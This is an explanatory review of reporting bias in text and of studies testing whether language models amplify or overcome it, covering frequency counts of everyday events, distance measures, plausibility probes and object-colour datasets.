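# Do language models overcome or amplify reporting bias in text?

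## What is reporting bias, and what would it mean for a model to overcome it?

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. People seldom write down what everyone already knows, so a large body of text over-represents the unusual. Human readers can correct for this using their experience outside the text, but a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has far less other information to draw on. After training, its picture of the world could be as skewed as the text, less skewed, or more skewed, and researchers have found some evidence for each.

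The problem is older than these models. In 2013, Gordon and Van Durme raised it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, written for researchers who were mining the web for common-sense knowledge. These researchers usually assumed that the more often a claim appears, the more likely it is to be true. That assumption works badly for people's everyday activities but tolerably well for astronomy. From a large collection of text, Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims, extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the reverse.

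### Murders, breaths and plane crashes

Gordon and Van Durme took most of their counts from a Google collection of word sequences from about a trillion words of web text, dating from around 2006. "Murdered" appears there 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" brings the count for breathing to about 1.9 million, still almost a million below "murdered". "Were late" appears in descriptions of people fifteen times as often as "were on time". Phrases such as "my head" or "her head" occur 18.9 million times and the same phrases with "gallbladder" 17,419 times, although nearly everybody has both.

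These figures count words rather than events, and one murder can appear on thousands of pages. The counting method also matters. Knext, run on a different collection of text, found the claim that a person may breathe 41,215 times and that a person may murder someone 16,890 times. This reverses the order, partly because the program discards mentions of murder that don't specify a victim. So the exact ratio between two words shouldn't carry much weight.

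The figures for crashes are better evidence because crashes have a measured real-world frequency. In the United States in 2006, there was one motorcycle crash for every 122,209 miles travelled and one plane crash for every 79.7 million miles, even counting any event that damaged the plane as a crash. Motorcycles therefore crashed about 650 times as often per mile. Yet the web text mentions plane crashes 603,933 times and motorcycle crashes only 269,158 times. Dividing mentions by crashes gives roughly 7,300 mentions for each of that year's 83 plane crashes, fewer than three for each motorcycle crash, and less than half a mention for each car crash. The text covers more than one year and one country, so these ratios are meaningful only when compared with each other, but they show plane crashes getting thousands of times as many mentions per crash as motorcycle or car crashes.

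### Why people leave out the ordinary

Gordon and Van Durme give two causes of reporting bias. One is the habit of speaking cooperatively. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) held that people in conversation follow an unspoken agreement to be useful to one another, which he spelled out as a set of maxims. The maxim of quantity is to say as much as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. Grice compares this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six.

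People rarely mention that people breathe, because listeners already know it. Grice's maxim against saying more than is needed explains this omission, though he thought the separate maxim "Be relevant" might explain it too. People keep this habit however much they write. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) make this point about image captions in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. A person describing a picture of two pets will write "a cat and a dog" and leave out which one is on the left, and a billion more captions by people with the same habit won't change the proportion that say which animal is where.

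The other cause is that some topics interest people regardless of how common they are. News coverage of deaths makes this measurable, since governments count deaths. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares fifteen causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of those deaths and 7% of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the country that year, the ratio was over 18,000. Heart disease makes a poor headline because it kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day, so the story would be the same each day.

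Gordon and Van Durme drew five hypotheses from these two causes. The most familiar is that the more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence. For example, they are more likely to tell a friend that a man has one leg than that he has two, or that a pencil is blue than that it is yellow.

Their next hypothesis describes an opposing effect, which is that the more people value something, the more likely they are to report it, *even if it is unsurprising*. Accounts of a forest fire give the number of homes destroyed and people hurt, but seldom the number of chipmunks hurt. Someone describing a new acquaintance may well mention brown hair, though it is very common. In the Google counts, brown hair appears more often than red hair, 594,997 times to 382,989. That order matches how common the two colors are, though red hair is still heavily overrepresented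 given how few people have it.

This complicates any simple correction. If text only favoured rare things, we could invert the counts to estimate real frequencies. But a high count may mean that a thing is rare, that people care about it, or that it is common and people care about it. Everybody expects a person to have both a head and a gallbladder, so surprise can't explain why heads are mentioned a thousand times as often. What people care about, or have occasion to talk about, can explain it. Text may therefore represent an ordinary event fairly well if it matters to people, but hardly mention an equally ordinary event that matters to nobody.

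The first of the remaining three hypotheses is that even unusual facts go unreported if they are trivial, such as a scratch on the left bicep. The second is that the bias varies with the kind of writing, so that sports pages over-report matches and an encyclopedia differs from a novel. The third is that some knowledge hardly appears in text because people acquire it before they can speak or while learning to. For example, people rarely write that a solid object keeps its shape, that nothing can be in two places at once, or that someone who dies is then dead.

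Gordon and Van Durme warned that, at worst, reporting bias may limit how much human knowledge anyone can learn from text, but they did not consider the question settled. A reader can infer from "both my legs hurt" that the speaker has two legs, which people almost never state outright. For some tasks, the skewed frequencies are also the right ones. Grammar analysis, for example, depends on how often writers make "cat" the subject of "meow", not on how often cats meow.

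### How a language model learns

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, divide its training into three stages. In the first, pretraining, the model works through an enormous quantity of web pages, books, encyclopedia articles and the like, and at each point predicts the next word. The training procedure then looks at the word that actually came next, $w$, and computes a loss,

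$$\text{loss} = -\log p(w),$$

which is small if the model gave that word a high probability and large if it gave it a low one. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the loss down, and repeats this billions of times. The product is a *base model*. In the second stage, instruction tuning, developers continue the training on examples of instructions paired with good responses. In the third, preference training, they take pairs of answers of which people (or models standing in for people) preferred one, and push the model towards the preferred kind. A *multimodal model* learns from images as well as text.

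Some of the models in the earlier experiments, such as BERT and RoBERTa, are instead trained to predict a hidden word in a sentence from the words on both sides. That makes them convenient for fill-in-the-blank tests, the most common kind of *probe* (a test of what a model has learned).

When a model sees the same context many times in training, its average loss is lowest if it gives each word the probability with which that word follows the context in the text. The target of pretraining is therefore text frequency, and nothing in the loss formula refers to the world. From this alone, one would expect a base model to reproduce the reporting bias of its text unchanged.

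A language model is trained to predict the words that fit each particular context. The words that come before "banana" in a shopping blog differ from those that come after "most ripe bananas are", and someone who writes the second phrase will probably finish it truthfully. A model that predicted text perfectly could thus give a skewed answer to one prompt and a correct answer to another. This is why a model can in principle overcome the bias, and why the wording of a probe matters so much in practice.

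### Four distributions

A distribution here is a set of shares that add up to one, such as the share of each colour. Any claim that a model overcomes reporting bias involves at least three distributions, and usually a stand-in for one of them.

The *world* distribution, $W$, consists of real-world proportions, such as the fraction of bananas that are yellow. Defining it takes some care, since that fraction is higher in kitchens than on plantations. For most everyday matters, nobody has measured it.

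The *text* distribution, $T$, comes from counting. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, define the text share of a colour as the number of times it appears directly before the object's name, divided by the number of times any colour does:

$$T(\text{yellow}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{"yellow banana"})}{\sum_{c}\text{count}(\text{"}c\text{ banana"})}$$

Researchers often use *human judgments*, $H$, as a proxy for the world. Paik and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how often an object comes in each of eleven colours, then rescaled the ratings to add up to one. Lemons came out only 73% yellow, which reflects the rating scale more than the colour of lemons. Human judgments are also subject to reporting bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals matched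 the poor information about colour in sighted people's speech.

*Event knowledge in large language models* says that skewed language also shapes what humans learn, which matters when interpreting a model's agreement with people.

The *model* distribution, $M$, consists of the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. Shwartz and Choi (2020), who posed the question in this form in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, caution that these probabilities are not frequencies. Researchers use them as a proxy for plausibility, and they change with the prompt's wording.

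### From the world to the text: bananas

To see how the distributions are related, suppose that 90% of bananas are yellow and 10% are green, and that writers mention yellow and green bananas in proportion to their numbers. Suppose also that writers state the colour in 1% of mentions of yellow bananas, because readers already assume it, and in 20% of mentions of green ones.

Take 1,000 mentions. Of these, 900 concern yellow bananas, and 9 of the 900 include the word "yellow". The other 100 concern green bananas, and 20 of them include the word "green". That makes 29 named colours, of which 9 are yellow: 31%. In general, if $r(c)$ is the rate at which writers name colour $c$,

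$$T(c) = \frac{W(c)\,r(c)}{\sum_{c'} W(c')\,r(c')}$$

In this example, yellow bananas outnumber green ones nine to one, but writers mention green ones more than twice as often. Paik and colleagues found "green banana" more often than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books, so at least the direction is realistic. Only the ratio between the two naming rates affects the result. If writers named both colours twice as often, yellow would still make up 31% of the colours named. It would also make up 31% if only 31% of bananas were yellow and writers named both colours equally often, so no one can tell from the named colours alone which of these cases produced them.

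When a model estimates what share of bananas is yellow, it *overcomes* reporting bias if its estimate $M$ is closer to the true share $W$ than the text's share $T$ is, so that $d(M,W) < d(T,W)$, where $d$ is distance. It *reproduces* the bias if $M$ is about equal to $T$, and *amplifies* it if $M$ is further from the true share than $T$ is, so that $d(M,W) > d(T,W)$. An estimate of 20% yellow amplifies the bias, 31% reproduces it, 60% partly overcomes it, and 90% overcomes it fully. A model can also overshoot. An estimate of 98% is much closer to the true share than the text is, but it understates how common green bananas are.

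An error amplifies reporting bias only if it is in the same direction as the bias in the text, so a model's distance from the world is not enough to define amplification. A model that put half its probability on bananas being blue would be far from the actual distribution of banana colors, but reporting bias would not be the cause.

Researchers also differ in how they make the comparison. Paik and colleagues test whether the model agrees with human judgments better than the text does, and count an improvement as mitigation and a decline as amplification. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, also test whether the model agrees better with human judgments than with the text, which is harder to pass for a model that has removed only part of the bias. The estimate of 60% yellow is 30 percentage points from the real-world figure, compared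 with 59 for the text, so it has removed about half the bias. But it is only 29 points from the text's figure, so it is still slightly closer to the text than to the world.

Shwartz and Choi also use "overcome" more loosely, for a model that has learned trivial facts its training text never states. Such a model can still greatly overestimate how common murder is, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

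### How to measure the distance

*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of objects for which the model's most probable answer is the colour with the largest share in $W$ or $H$. It is easy to understand but covers only the model's top answer.

*Spearman correlation*, written $\rho$, compares two rankings. List the colours from most to least common according to the model, do the same according to people, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of colour $i$. With $n$ colours and no ties,

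$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation $\rho$ runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, though papers often multiply it by 100. It can disagree sharply with top-1 accuracy. If a model ranks eleven colours correctly except for swapping the first two, $\rho$ is 0.99, but the model's top choice is wrong.

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) works on the shares themselves:

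$$D_{\text{KL}}(W\,\|\,M) = \sum_c W(c)\log\frac{W(c)}{M(c)}$$

This divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for something that really happens approaches zero. Swapping $W$ and $M$ generally changes its value. In this order, each term is weighted by the event's probability in the world, so exaggerating a very rare event increases the divergence mainly by taking probability away from common events.

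*Jensen–Shannon divergence* removes the asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their average, $A = \tfrac{1}{2}(W+M)$:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(W,M) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(W\,\|\,A) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(M\,\|\,A)$$

It never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. For the bananas, with natural logarithms throughout, the measures come out as follows.

| Model's estimate for yellow | Top colour | Spearman | KL divergence from world | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Verdict |
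|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | green | −1 | 1.15 | 0.28 | amplifies |
| 31% | green | −1 | 0.77 | 0.20 | reproduces |
| 60% | yellow | 1 | 0.23 | 0.06 | partly overcomes |
| 90% | yellow | 1 | 0 | 0 | fully overcomes |
| 98% | yellow | 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | overshoots |

With only two colours, top-1 accuracy and Spearman correlation change only when the model's estimate for the more common colour passes 50%, going from entirely wrong to entirely right. They can't distinguish a model that amplifies the bias from one that merely reproduces it, or a model that gives green bananas four times their real share from one that has the proportions right. A model can therefore score highly for naming typical colours and still poorly estimate how common the exceptions are.

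## Do language models misjudge how common everyday events are?

Gordon and Van Durme compared how often everyday actions happen with how often text mentions them. In 2020, Shwartz and Choi repeated the comparison with three language models added, to test whether the models' scores were closer to real frequencies than word counts are. They concluded that the scores were further off and that language models amplify reporting bias. That conclusion rests largely on one summary number per model, and the underlying figures clearly support it for only one of the three models.

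### Twenty things that people do

Shwartz and Choi listed actions and events in people's lives and estimated how often each occurs in an American lifetime of 78.54 years. A person who takes 23,040 breaths a day takes 660 million in a lifetime. Three meals a day add up to about 86,000, and death counts once. For rarer events, they used published US statistics, such as the proportion of deaths that are murders (one in 229). Dividing each figure by the total gives that action or event's share of all occurrences on the list.

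To calculate the text shares, the researchers again used the Google collection of web text, counting the verbs that follow "person is", or just "person" where the longer phrase had no matches. BERT and RoBERTa filled the blank in four sentences: "The person is ___", "The person ___", "People are ___" and "All people ___". GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that only predicts the next word, continued openings such as "The person is". The researchers kept the verbs from each model's 5,000 most likely words, took each verb's highest score across the sentences, and scaled the scores to add up to one. They also grouped related words, so "inhale" counted as breathing.

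Some of the resulting shares:

| Action | World | Google text | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 52.6% | 9.2% | 17.4% | 0.87% | 0.57% |
| Breathing | 24.2% | 0.35% | 2.0% | 0.81% | 0.03% |
| Blinking | 12.6% | 0.07% | 0.16% | 0 | 0 |
| Eating | 0.003% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.15% |
| Getting married | almost 0 | 0.48% | 5.4% | 22.6% | 0.06% |
| Dying | almost 0 | 15.5% | 3.7% | 16.6% | 1.4% |
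| Being murdered | almost 0 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0.13% |

The KL divergence from real-world frequencies was 2.94 for the Google text, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. Shwartz and Choi report that, among frequent actions, the models did better than the text on blinking and eating but worse on thinking and breathing. They also report that the models exaggerated the frequency of rare events such as dying even more than the text did.

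The text and all three models rank being murdered above breathing. Being murdered has 8.5 times the share of breathing in the text, 9.7 times in RoBERTa, 4.6 times in GPT-2 and 2.5 times in BERT. In an actual lifetime, breaths outnumber murders by about 150 billion to one. All three models are therefore very far from reality on this comparison, but GPT-2 and BERT are closer to it than the text is.

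### Checking the divergences

Because KL divergence weights each action by its real frequency, these figures depend almost entirely on thinking, breathing and blinking, and hardly at all on rare events such as dying. Those three actions make up 89% of the real total, while the other seventeen in the published table make up about 0.005%. Talking, which is in the list of search words but not in the table, presumably accounts for the remaining 11%. The results therefore depend heavily on the estimate of 50,000 thoughts a day, which comes from a website called Subliminal Pro. It isn't clear what counts as one thought.

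The divergence of 3.77 reported for BERT is inconsistent with the table. On all three of the actions that matter, BERT's shares are closer to real-world frequencies than the text's are. With natural logarithms, those actions contribute about 1.7 to BERT's divergence and 2.6 to the text's. BERT could reach 3.77 only by giving talking almost no probability, yet "said" is among its ten most likely words for "The person ___". BERT's share for dying is also less than a quarter of the text's. Either the table or the 3.77 must be wrong, and if the 3.77 is wrong, BERT overcame part of the bias.

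RoBERTa and GPT-2 both score zero for blinking, which should make their divergence infinite. If we leave out blinking and give talking the share missing from the table, we get 3.09 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for GPT-2, almost exactly the published values. Shwartz and Choi's calculation therefore probably left out blinking too, which makes these two models look more accurate than they are.

GPT-2 gives the same ten most likely verbs, with the same scores, after "The person" and after "The person is". The list begins with "let", "see" and "make", which hardly fit after "The person is", so GPT-2's scores probably don't reflect the prompts at all.

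RoBERTa remains the clearest case of amplification. It assigns 38% of its probability to abuse, injury, rape, killing, arrest and murder combined, compared with 18% in the Google text and 15% for BERT. But the cause may be the training text rather than the model. Shwartz and Choi point out that RoBERTa learned from the web, which includes crime news, and BERT partly from Wikipedia, which has many biographies of dead people. Neither learned from the 2006 Google collection behind the 18% figure, so showing that a model amplifies the bias in its training text would require counting the words in that text.

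Some of the search words also match more than the events they stand for. "The person is married" describes a state that can last fifty years, but the experiment treats it as a wedding, which happens to the average person 1.66 times. "Being named" has the largest text share, 25%, because the search covers "called" as well as "named", and people are called many things after they are named.

### Faucets and parking tickets

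Shwartz and Choi also tested which outcomes models predict for an event. Gordon and Van Durme had argued that writers mention an outcome mostly when it was uncertain, because a predictable one, such as water coming out when a man turns on a faucet, is hardly worth mentioning. So Shwartz and Choi gave several models the sentence "The man turned on the faucet", followed by "As a result", and had them complete the text.

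GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, continued with "the water started running in a steady stream". The largest GPT-2 produced "the water in the bathtub began to flow", but also "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere". The smallest GPT-2 produced a continuation in which a fire broke out.

The most dramatic of these came from methods that pick each word at random from the more likely candidates, so a single odd continuation is weak evidence. Beam search is more informative because it looks for a continuation with a high probability overall. With beam search, the largest GPT-2 wrote that water gushed out of the sink. When the prompt described a man who received a parking ticket, GPT wrote that he paid it, while the smallest and largest GPT-2 both wrote that he was arrested.

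The researchers measured this with COPA, a multiple-choice test of causes and effects. In one question, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the options are "she lost her appetite" and "she poured milk in the bowl". The researchers joined each option to the event with phrases such as "so" or "as a result", and took the option in the most probable sentence as the model's answer. None of the models was trained on the task. The largest GPT-2 was the most accurate, at 0.61. GPT scored 0.59, the smallest GPT-2 0.58, and the two sizes of XLNet, another model of the time, 0.55 and 0.43. Always choosing whichever answer position is more often correct would score 0.55.

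These results are poor, but they provide little evidence about reporting bias. Pouring milk on cereal is the more ordinary event, and it is the wrong answer because a bug doesn't cause it. A model could fail COPA because it reasons poorly about causes, without any tendency to choose dramatic events. A test could detect that tendency only if its wrong answers were the sensational ones.

### What a writer would put next

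A more basic objection to reading these scores as beliefs about the world is that they estimate how likely a writer is to use a word in a given place. Writers who put "breathing" after "The person is" are probably writing something like a first-aid manual. If murder has 8.5 times the share of breathing in text and breaths outnumber murders by 150 billion to one, then writers mention a murder about a trillion times as often, per occurrence, as a breath. A model that had learned perfectly how often each event happens and how often writers mention it would still have to give "murdered" the higher score to predict the text well.

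Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate this objection with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that completes a sentence about a toss should reproduce how often writers mention heads relative to tails. Heads would make up 60% of those mentions only if writers reported every toss faithfully, but they leave out results that are too obvious. A model that must predict the result of a toss should put close to 100% probability on heads, because always answering heads gives the best chance of being right. Wagner and Abend argue that the only way to get 60% from a model that has learned the coin's bias is to ask it to state the probability as a number.

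They admit that models' written probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance don't happen 70% of the time. But they cite evidence that these probabilities are still better than word scores. They also think the errors are easier to fix, since further training can improve written probabilities, whereas getting word scores right requires different text or a different loss.

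The action experiment still has some value despite this objection. Anyone who uses these models' scores to measure plausibility will rate murder as more plausible than breathing, whatever the models have learned about breathing. But the experiment can't show whether the models represent murder as more common, because a model could produce the same scores whether or not it had learned anything about breathing.

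### The same words in a different order

A fairer test keeps the words the same and changes only the event. *Event knowledge in large language models* does this with pairs of sentences in which the two participants swap places. In one set of 128 pairs, a person acts on an object, and the swap makes the event impossible: "The teacher bought the laptop" becomes "The laptop bought the teacher". In another set of 129 pairs, both participants are people or animals, and the swap only makes the event unlikely: "The nanny tutored the boy" becomes "The boy tutored the nanny".

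The researchers added up the log probabilities of the words in each sentence, and counted a pair as correct if the plausible version scored higher. "Nanny" may be a rare word, but it is in both versions, so its rarity cannot decide the answer. For comparison, people in the United States rated how likely each event was on a scale from 1 to 7, and 658 of them passed the checks for language and attention. A further set of 395 pairs changes the object instead of swapping the participants, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". These are the proportions of pairs with the correct order:

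| | Possible or impossible (swap) | Likely or unlikely (swap) | Likely or unlikely (new object) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| MPT | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| RoBERTa | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| BERT | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GPT-J | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Random guessing would score 0.5. All five models are base models, and the largest, MPT, has 30 billion *parameters* (adjustable numbers). The researchers also compared seven left-to-right models of different sizes. Even the smallest did well on impossible events. Accuracy on unlikely events rose steadily with size, though the largest model was still less accurate than people.

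These results are much better than the action experiment would suggest, and the same study helps to explain why. The models' scores for plausible and implausible sentences overlapped heavily when compared across all the sentences rather than within pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between likely and unlikely events was 0.38 in people's ratings and only 0.06 in the models' scores. Sentences with nearly the same meaning, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", got similar ratings from people (a correlation of 0.90) but less similar scores from the models (0.27 to 0.56). Word choice affects a model's score so strongly that comparing scores for different events, as a fill-in test of "breathing" against "murdered" does, mostly compares their words.

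*Event knowledge in large language models* offers reporting bias as one explanation for models' weaker results on unlikely events. People write about unlikely events disproportionately often, so a model may learn to give them about the same probability as likely ones. Hardly anyone writes about impossible events, such as a laptop buying a teacher, so the model correctly gives such sentences a low probability.

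Reporting bias is a plausible explanation for the models' mistakes, but the researchers did not count how often each kind of event appears in the training text, and the mistakes don't fit this explanation especially well. Most of the models scored "The trainee taught the craftsman" above "The craftsman taught the trainee", and "The trainer defied the biker" above the reverse. Neither preferred sentence describes an event that people would be especially likely to report. "The tour-guide chased the lion" does, but the researchers suspect that the unusual hyphen explains some of that error. They attribute other errors to rare words such as "milliner", and in a few pairs the human raters also preferred the supposedly implausible version.

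Grammar may also explain the gap. The verb "buy" needs a subject that can act, and a model can learn this rule from the many sentences about people buying things. No such rule excludes a boy from tutoring a nanny.

### When the impossible word fits the topic

In the swapped pairs, the better sentence always describes a typical event. A model might therefore succeed by recognising what is typical, without distinguishing the impossible from the merely odd. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated the two by changing only the last word of a sentence. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" can end in five ways:

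- "doctor", which is typical
- "patient", which is unusual but possible, and related to the topic
- "guest", which is unusual but possible, and unrelated
- "medication", which is impossible but related
- "stamp", which is impossible and unrelated

They tested 35 base models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, on 154 pairs of English sentences for each comparison. For models that had learned Mandarin, they also used a version with 57 pairs in that language. As before, a model is correct if it gives the possible sentence the higher probability.

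The models did well when the possible ending was typical, worse when it was unusual, and worse still when the impossible ending suited the topic. In the hardest comparison, "guest" against "medication", every model scored at chance or below, and the average was below chance in both languages.

Size didn't help. Michaelov and colleagues repeated the English tests on Pythia, a family of models that differ mainly in size, from 14 million parameters to 12 billion. The percentages of correct pairs for three of them, with the doctor and his substitutes standing for all the sentences, were:

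| Possible ending | Impossible ending | 14 million | 1 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 75.5 | 100 | 100 |
| doctor | medication | 60.6 | 90.3 | 92.3 |
| patient | stamp | 74.2 | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| patient | medication | 56.1 | 72.3 | 73.5 |
| guest | stamp | 56.1 | 78.1 | 73.5 |
| guest | medication | 29.7 | 33.5 | 29.0 |

Before training, when its parameters were still random, the largest Pythia model got 45.8% of the hardest pairs right. Training on text lowered that to 29%, but raised its score on the easy comparison, "doctor" against "stamp", from 43.9% to 100%.

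Reporting bias is a poor explanation for this. It makes text over-represent events that are rare but real, so it should raise the score of an unusual discoverer such as a guest, making the guest easier to tell from the medication. It gives no reason to expect a high score for medication, since nobody reports that a medication discovered a cure. Relatedness explains the result directly. Articles about cures use the word "medication" often and seldom mention guests, so a model that relies on topic will give the wrong sentence the higher score.

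The comparisons between possible events are consistent with this. If models overrated newsworthy discoveries, they should often rank both the patient and the guest above the doctor. But the largest Pythia model ranked the doctor above the guest in 98.1% of such pairs, and above the patient in only 77.4%. A cure discovered by a guest would be at least as newsworthy as one discovered by a patient, and the main difference between the two is that "patient" is related to the topic.

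Michaelov and colleagues checked that this wasn't an accident of word choice by modelling whether each answer was correct, using the relatedness, typicality and frequency of both final words. All three had separate effects, so a word also gains an advantage from being common. All their impossible sentences give an object a role that only a person or animal can fill, so the results may not extend to other kinds of impossibility. Readers could also take some of these sentences as unfinished, with "the brake" continuing as "the brake inspector". However, the researchers added a full stop to prevent this, and human raters found the impossible English sentences much less plausible than the possible ones.

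Relatedness can't explain all the errors in the earlier study. Swapping the nanny and the boy keeps the same words, equally related to tutoring, yet the models still got about a fifth of such pairs wrong. They more likely had trouble working out who usually does what to whom. Three of the study's four simpler programs, which had much less information to draw on than the large models, did no better than chance on these pairs. Larger models did better on the swapped pairs but not on the guest and the medication, which also suggests that the two kinds of error have different causes. Reporting bias may contribute to the errors on swapped pairs, but neither study isolates its effect.

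### Asking for the number

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the action experiment with current models and real statistics. The closest is *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025), which tests models using ten large US datasets on subjects such as health, jobs, spending, drug use and arrests. Unlike the sentence pairs, every question in this test has a measured real-world frequency.

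They questioned the models in two ways. In the first, the prompt is a question about one person, such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", and the researchers read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In the second, they ask what the probability is, and the model chooses from bands five percentage points wide. The score depends on how much closer to the world the model comes than an uninformed guess does:

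$$S = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{d(M,W)}{d(G,W)},\ 0\right)$$

Here $d$ is the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and $G$ is the guess, usually an equal probability for every answer. If the true figure were 20%, a guess of 50% would be 30 points off. A model that answered 35% would be 15 points off and score 50.

On the simpler questions, which divide people by one characteristic such as age, the best average was 22 out of 100 with the first method and 41 with the second. On questions that combine two to five characteristics, the best averages were 17 and 33. Asking for the number thus nearly doubled the best score, as Wagner and Abend would expect. The right answer about a single 16-year-old is probably "no", so a model that puts nearly all its probability on "no" makes a good guess about the person but a bad estimate of the share.

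Even the better scores are low. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both since superseded, beat the open models on a selection of the harder questions but still did poorly. On eleven questions where GPT-4.1 scored zero, it still scored zero on every one when it could search the web. Plečko and colleagues also calculated that giving the true national average for every group of people, ignoring all differences between groups, would score 46. If that were the zero point, every model's score would be close to zero. The comparison is a little harsh here, because knowing how common something is mostly means knowing the true average.

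The score also measures only distance, so a model that greatly overestimated how common drug use is could get the same 22 as one that greatly underestimated it. These results therefore can't distinguish a bias towards the dramatic from simple ignorance of the figures. The datasets also leave out breathing, blinking and other things too ordinary for a survey. The American Time Use Survey comes closer to everyday life. In the sample that *XChoice* (2026) draws from it, people average 578 minutes a day on sleep and personal care and 247 on work. But that study has models divide up a day as a particular person would, which tests how well they imitate people's choices, not their estimates of how common each activity is.

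## Do language models know the ordinary colours of things?

Reporting bias is easier to test with colours than with events such as breathing and murder. Hardly any everyday event has a measured frequency, but anyone can see what colour bananas usually are. A test that compares breathing with murder also compares two very different words, while English has only eleven basic colour words, which all fit the same gap in a sentence. People also tend to leave a colour out when it is obvious. In Google Books, Paik and colleagues found "green banana" about 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana".

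Earlier work suggested that models would do badly on colour. Shwartz and Choi cite a study by Weir and colleagues in which models did better on encyclopedic facts, such as a bear being an animal, than on properties people perceive with their senses, which writers mention less often. More recently, *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) used the typical colours of 708 kinds of object to test models that process images.

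### Grading models against Wikipedia

Shwartz and Choi collected every Wikipedia sentence in which one of eleven colours describes a noun, hid the colour, and had BERT and RoBERTa fill the gap. They kept 10,000 sentences for testing and used the other 1.17 million to train the models further on the same task (fine-tuning).

Before fine-tuning, the models correctly predicted the hidden colour in 49% to 56% of the test sentences, depending on the version. Fine-tuning raised this to between 68% and 70%. Always choosing the colour that most often accompanied the noun in the training sentences would have scored 36%. The hidden colour's average rank among the models' predictions also improved, from between 40th and 63rd to better than second. There were only eleven colours to choose from, so before fine-tuning the models must have ranked many words that aren't colours above the correct answer.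 Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning that the missing word is always a colour.

The larger problem is that the answer key came from text, so it carried the bias that the experiment was meant to detect. Shwartz and Choi admit this, and mention "blue cat" as one of the odd combinations in their data. In their example of a sentence about a tasty banana, neither of the two larger models had yellow among its three most likely colours before fine-tuning. Afterwards both put green first, which was also the most common colour for bananas in the training sentences. This counts as an improvement under the answer key. The experiment measures how closely a model matches the text, so it can't show whether fine-tuning made the model more or less accurate about the world.

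The answer key also makes a perfect score impossible. Even someone who knew exactly how common each car colour is couldn't tell which colour a particular writer had in mind, so 70% may be close to the best any model could do.

### Asking people instead

Paik and colleagues wanted reference data on objects' colours that didn't come from text. They first tried to take colours from an image search, but lighting varied and objects were hard to separate from their backgrounds, so people would have had to check the results anyway. They instead paid workers in the United States to rate how often each object comes in each colour, which produced the Color Dataset (CoDa).

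The objects came from a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers removed those that appear fewer than 25 times in Wikipedia, such as "dog bed", so that every model would have had a chance to learn about the rest. They also removed people, general categories such as food, transparent things such as windows, and names longer than two words. That left 521 objects. Each batch of 25 included spinach, and the researchers rejected any batch in which a worker rated spinach as 50% green or less. They dropped another ten ratings that disagreed with everyone else's. In one of these, a worker rated stop signs as equally red, yellow and green, probably thinking of traffic lights.

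If people leave out what listeners already assume, the bias should depend on how predictable an object's colour is. Hardly anyone needs to be told the colour of a carrot, but a shirt could be any colour. The researchers therefore sorted the objects by how widely people's ratings were spread across colours, whatever those colours were. This gave 198 single-colour objects, such as carrots and spinach, 208 multi-colour objects, such as apples and wine, and 115 any-colour objects, such as shirts and cars.

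Writers name colours less often for objects that usually have one colour, as reporting bias predicts. In Google Books, a colour comes directly before the name of a single-colour object in 5.6% of mentions, compared with 9.7% for multi-colour objects and 20.3% for any-colour objects. The order is the same in Wikipedia, though the rates are much lower (1.5%, 1.9% and 3.0%).

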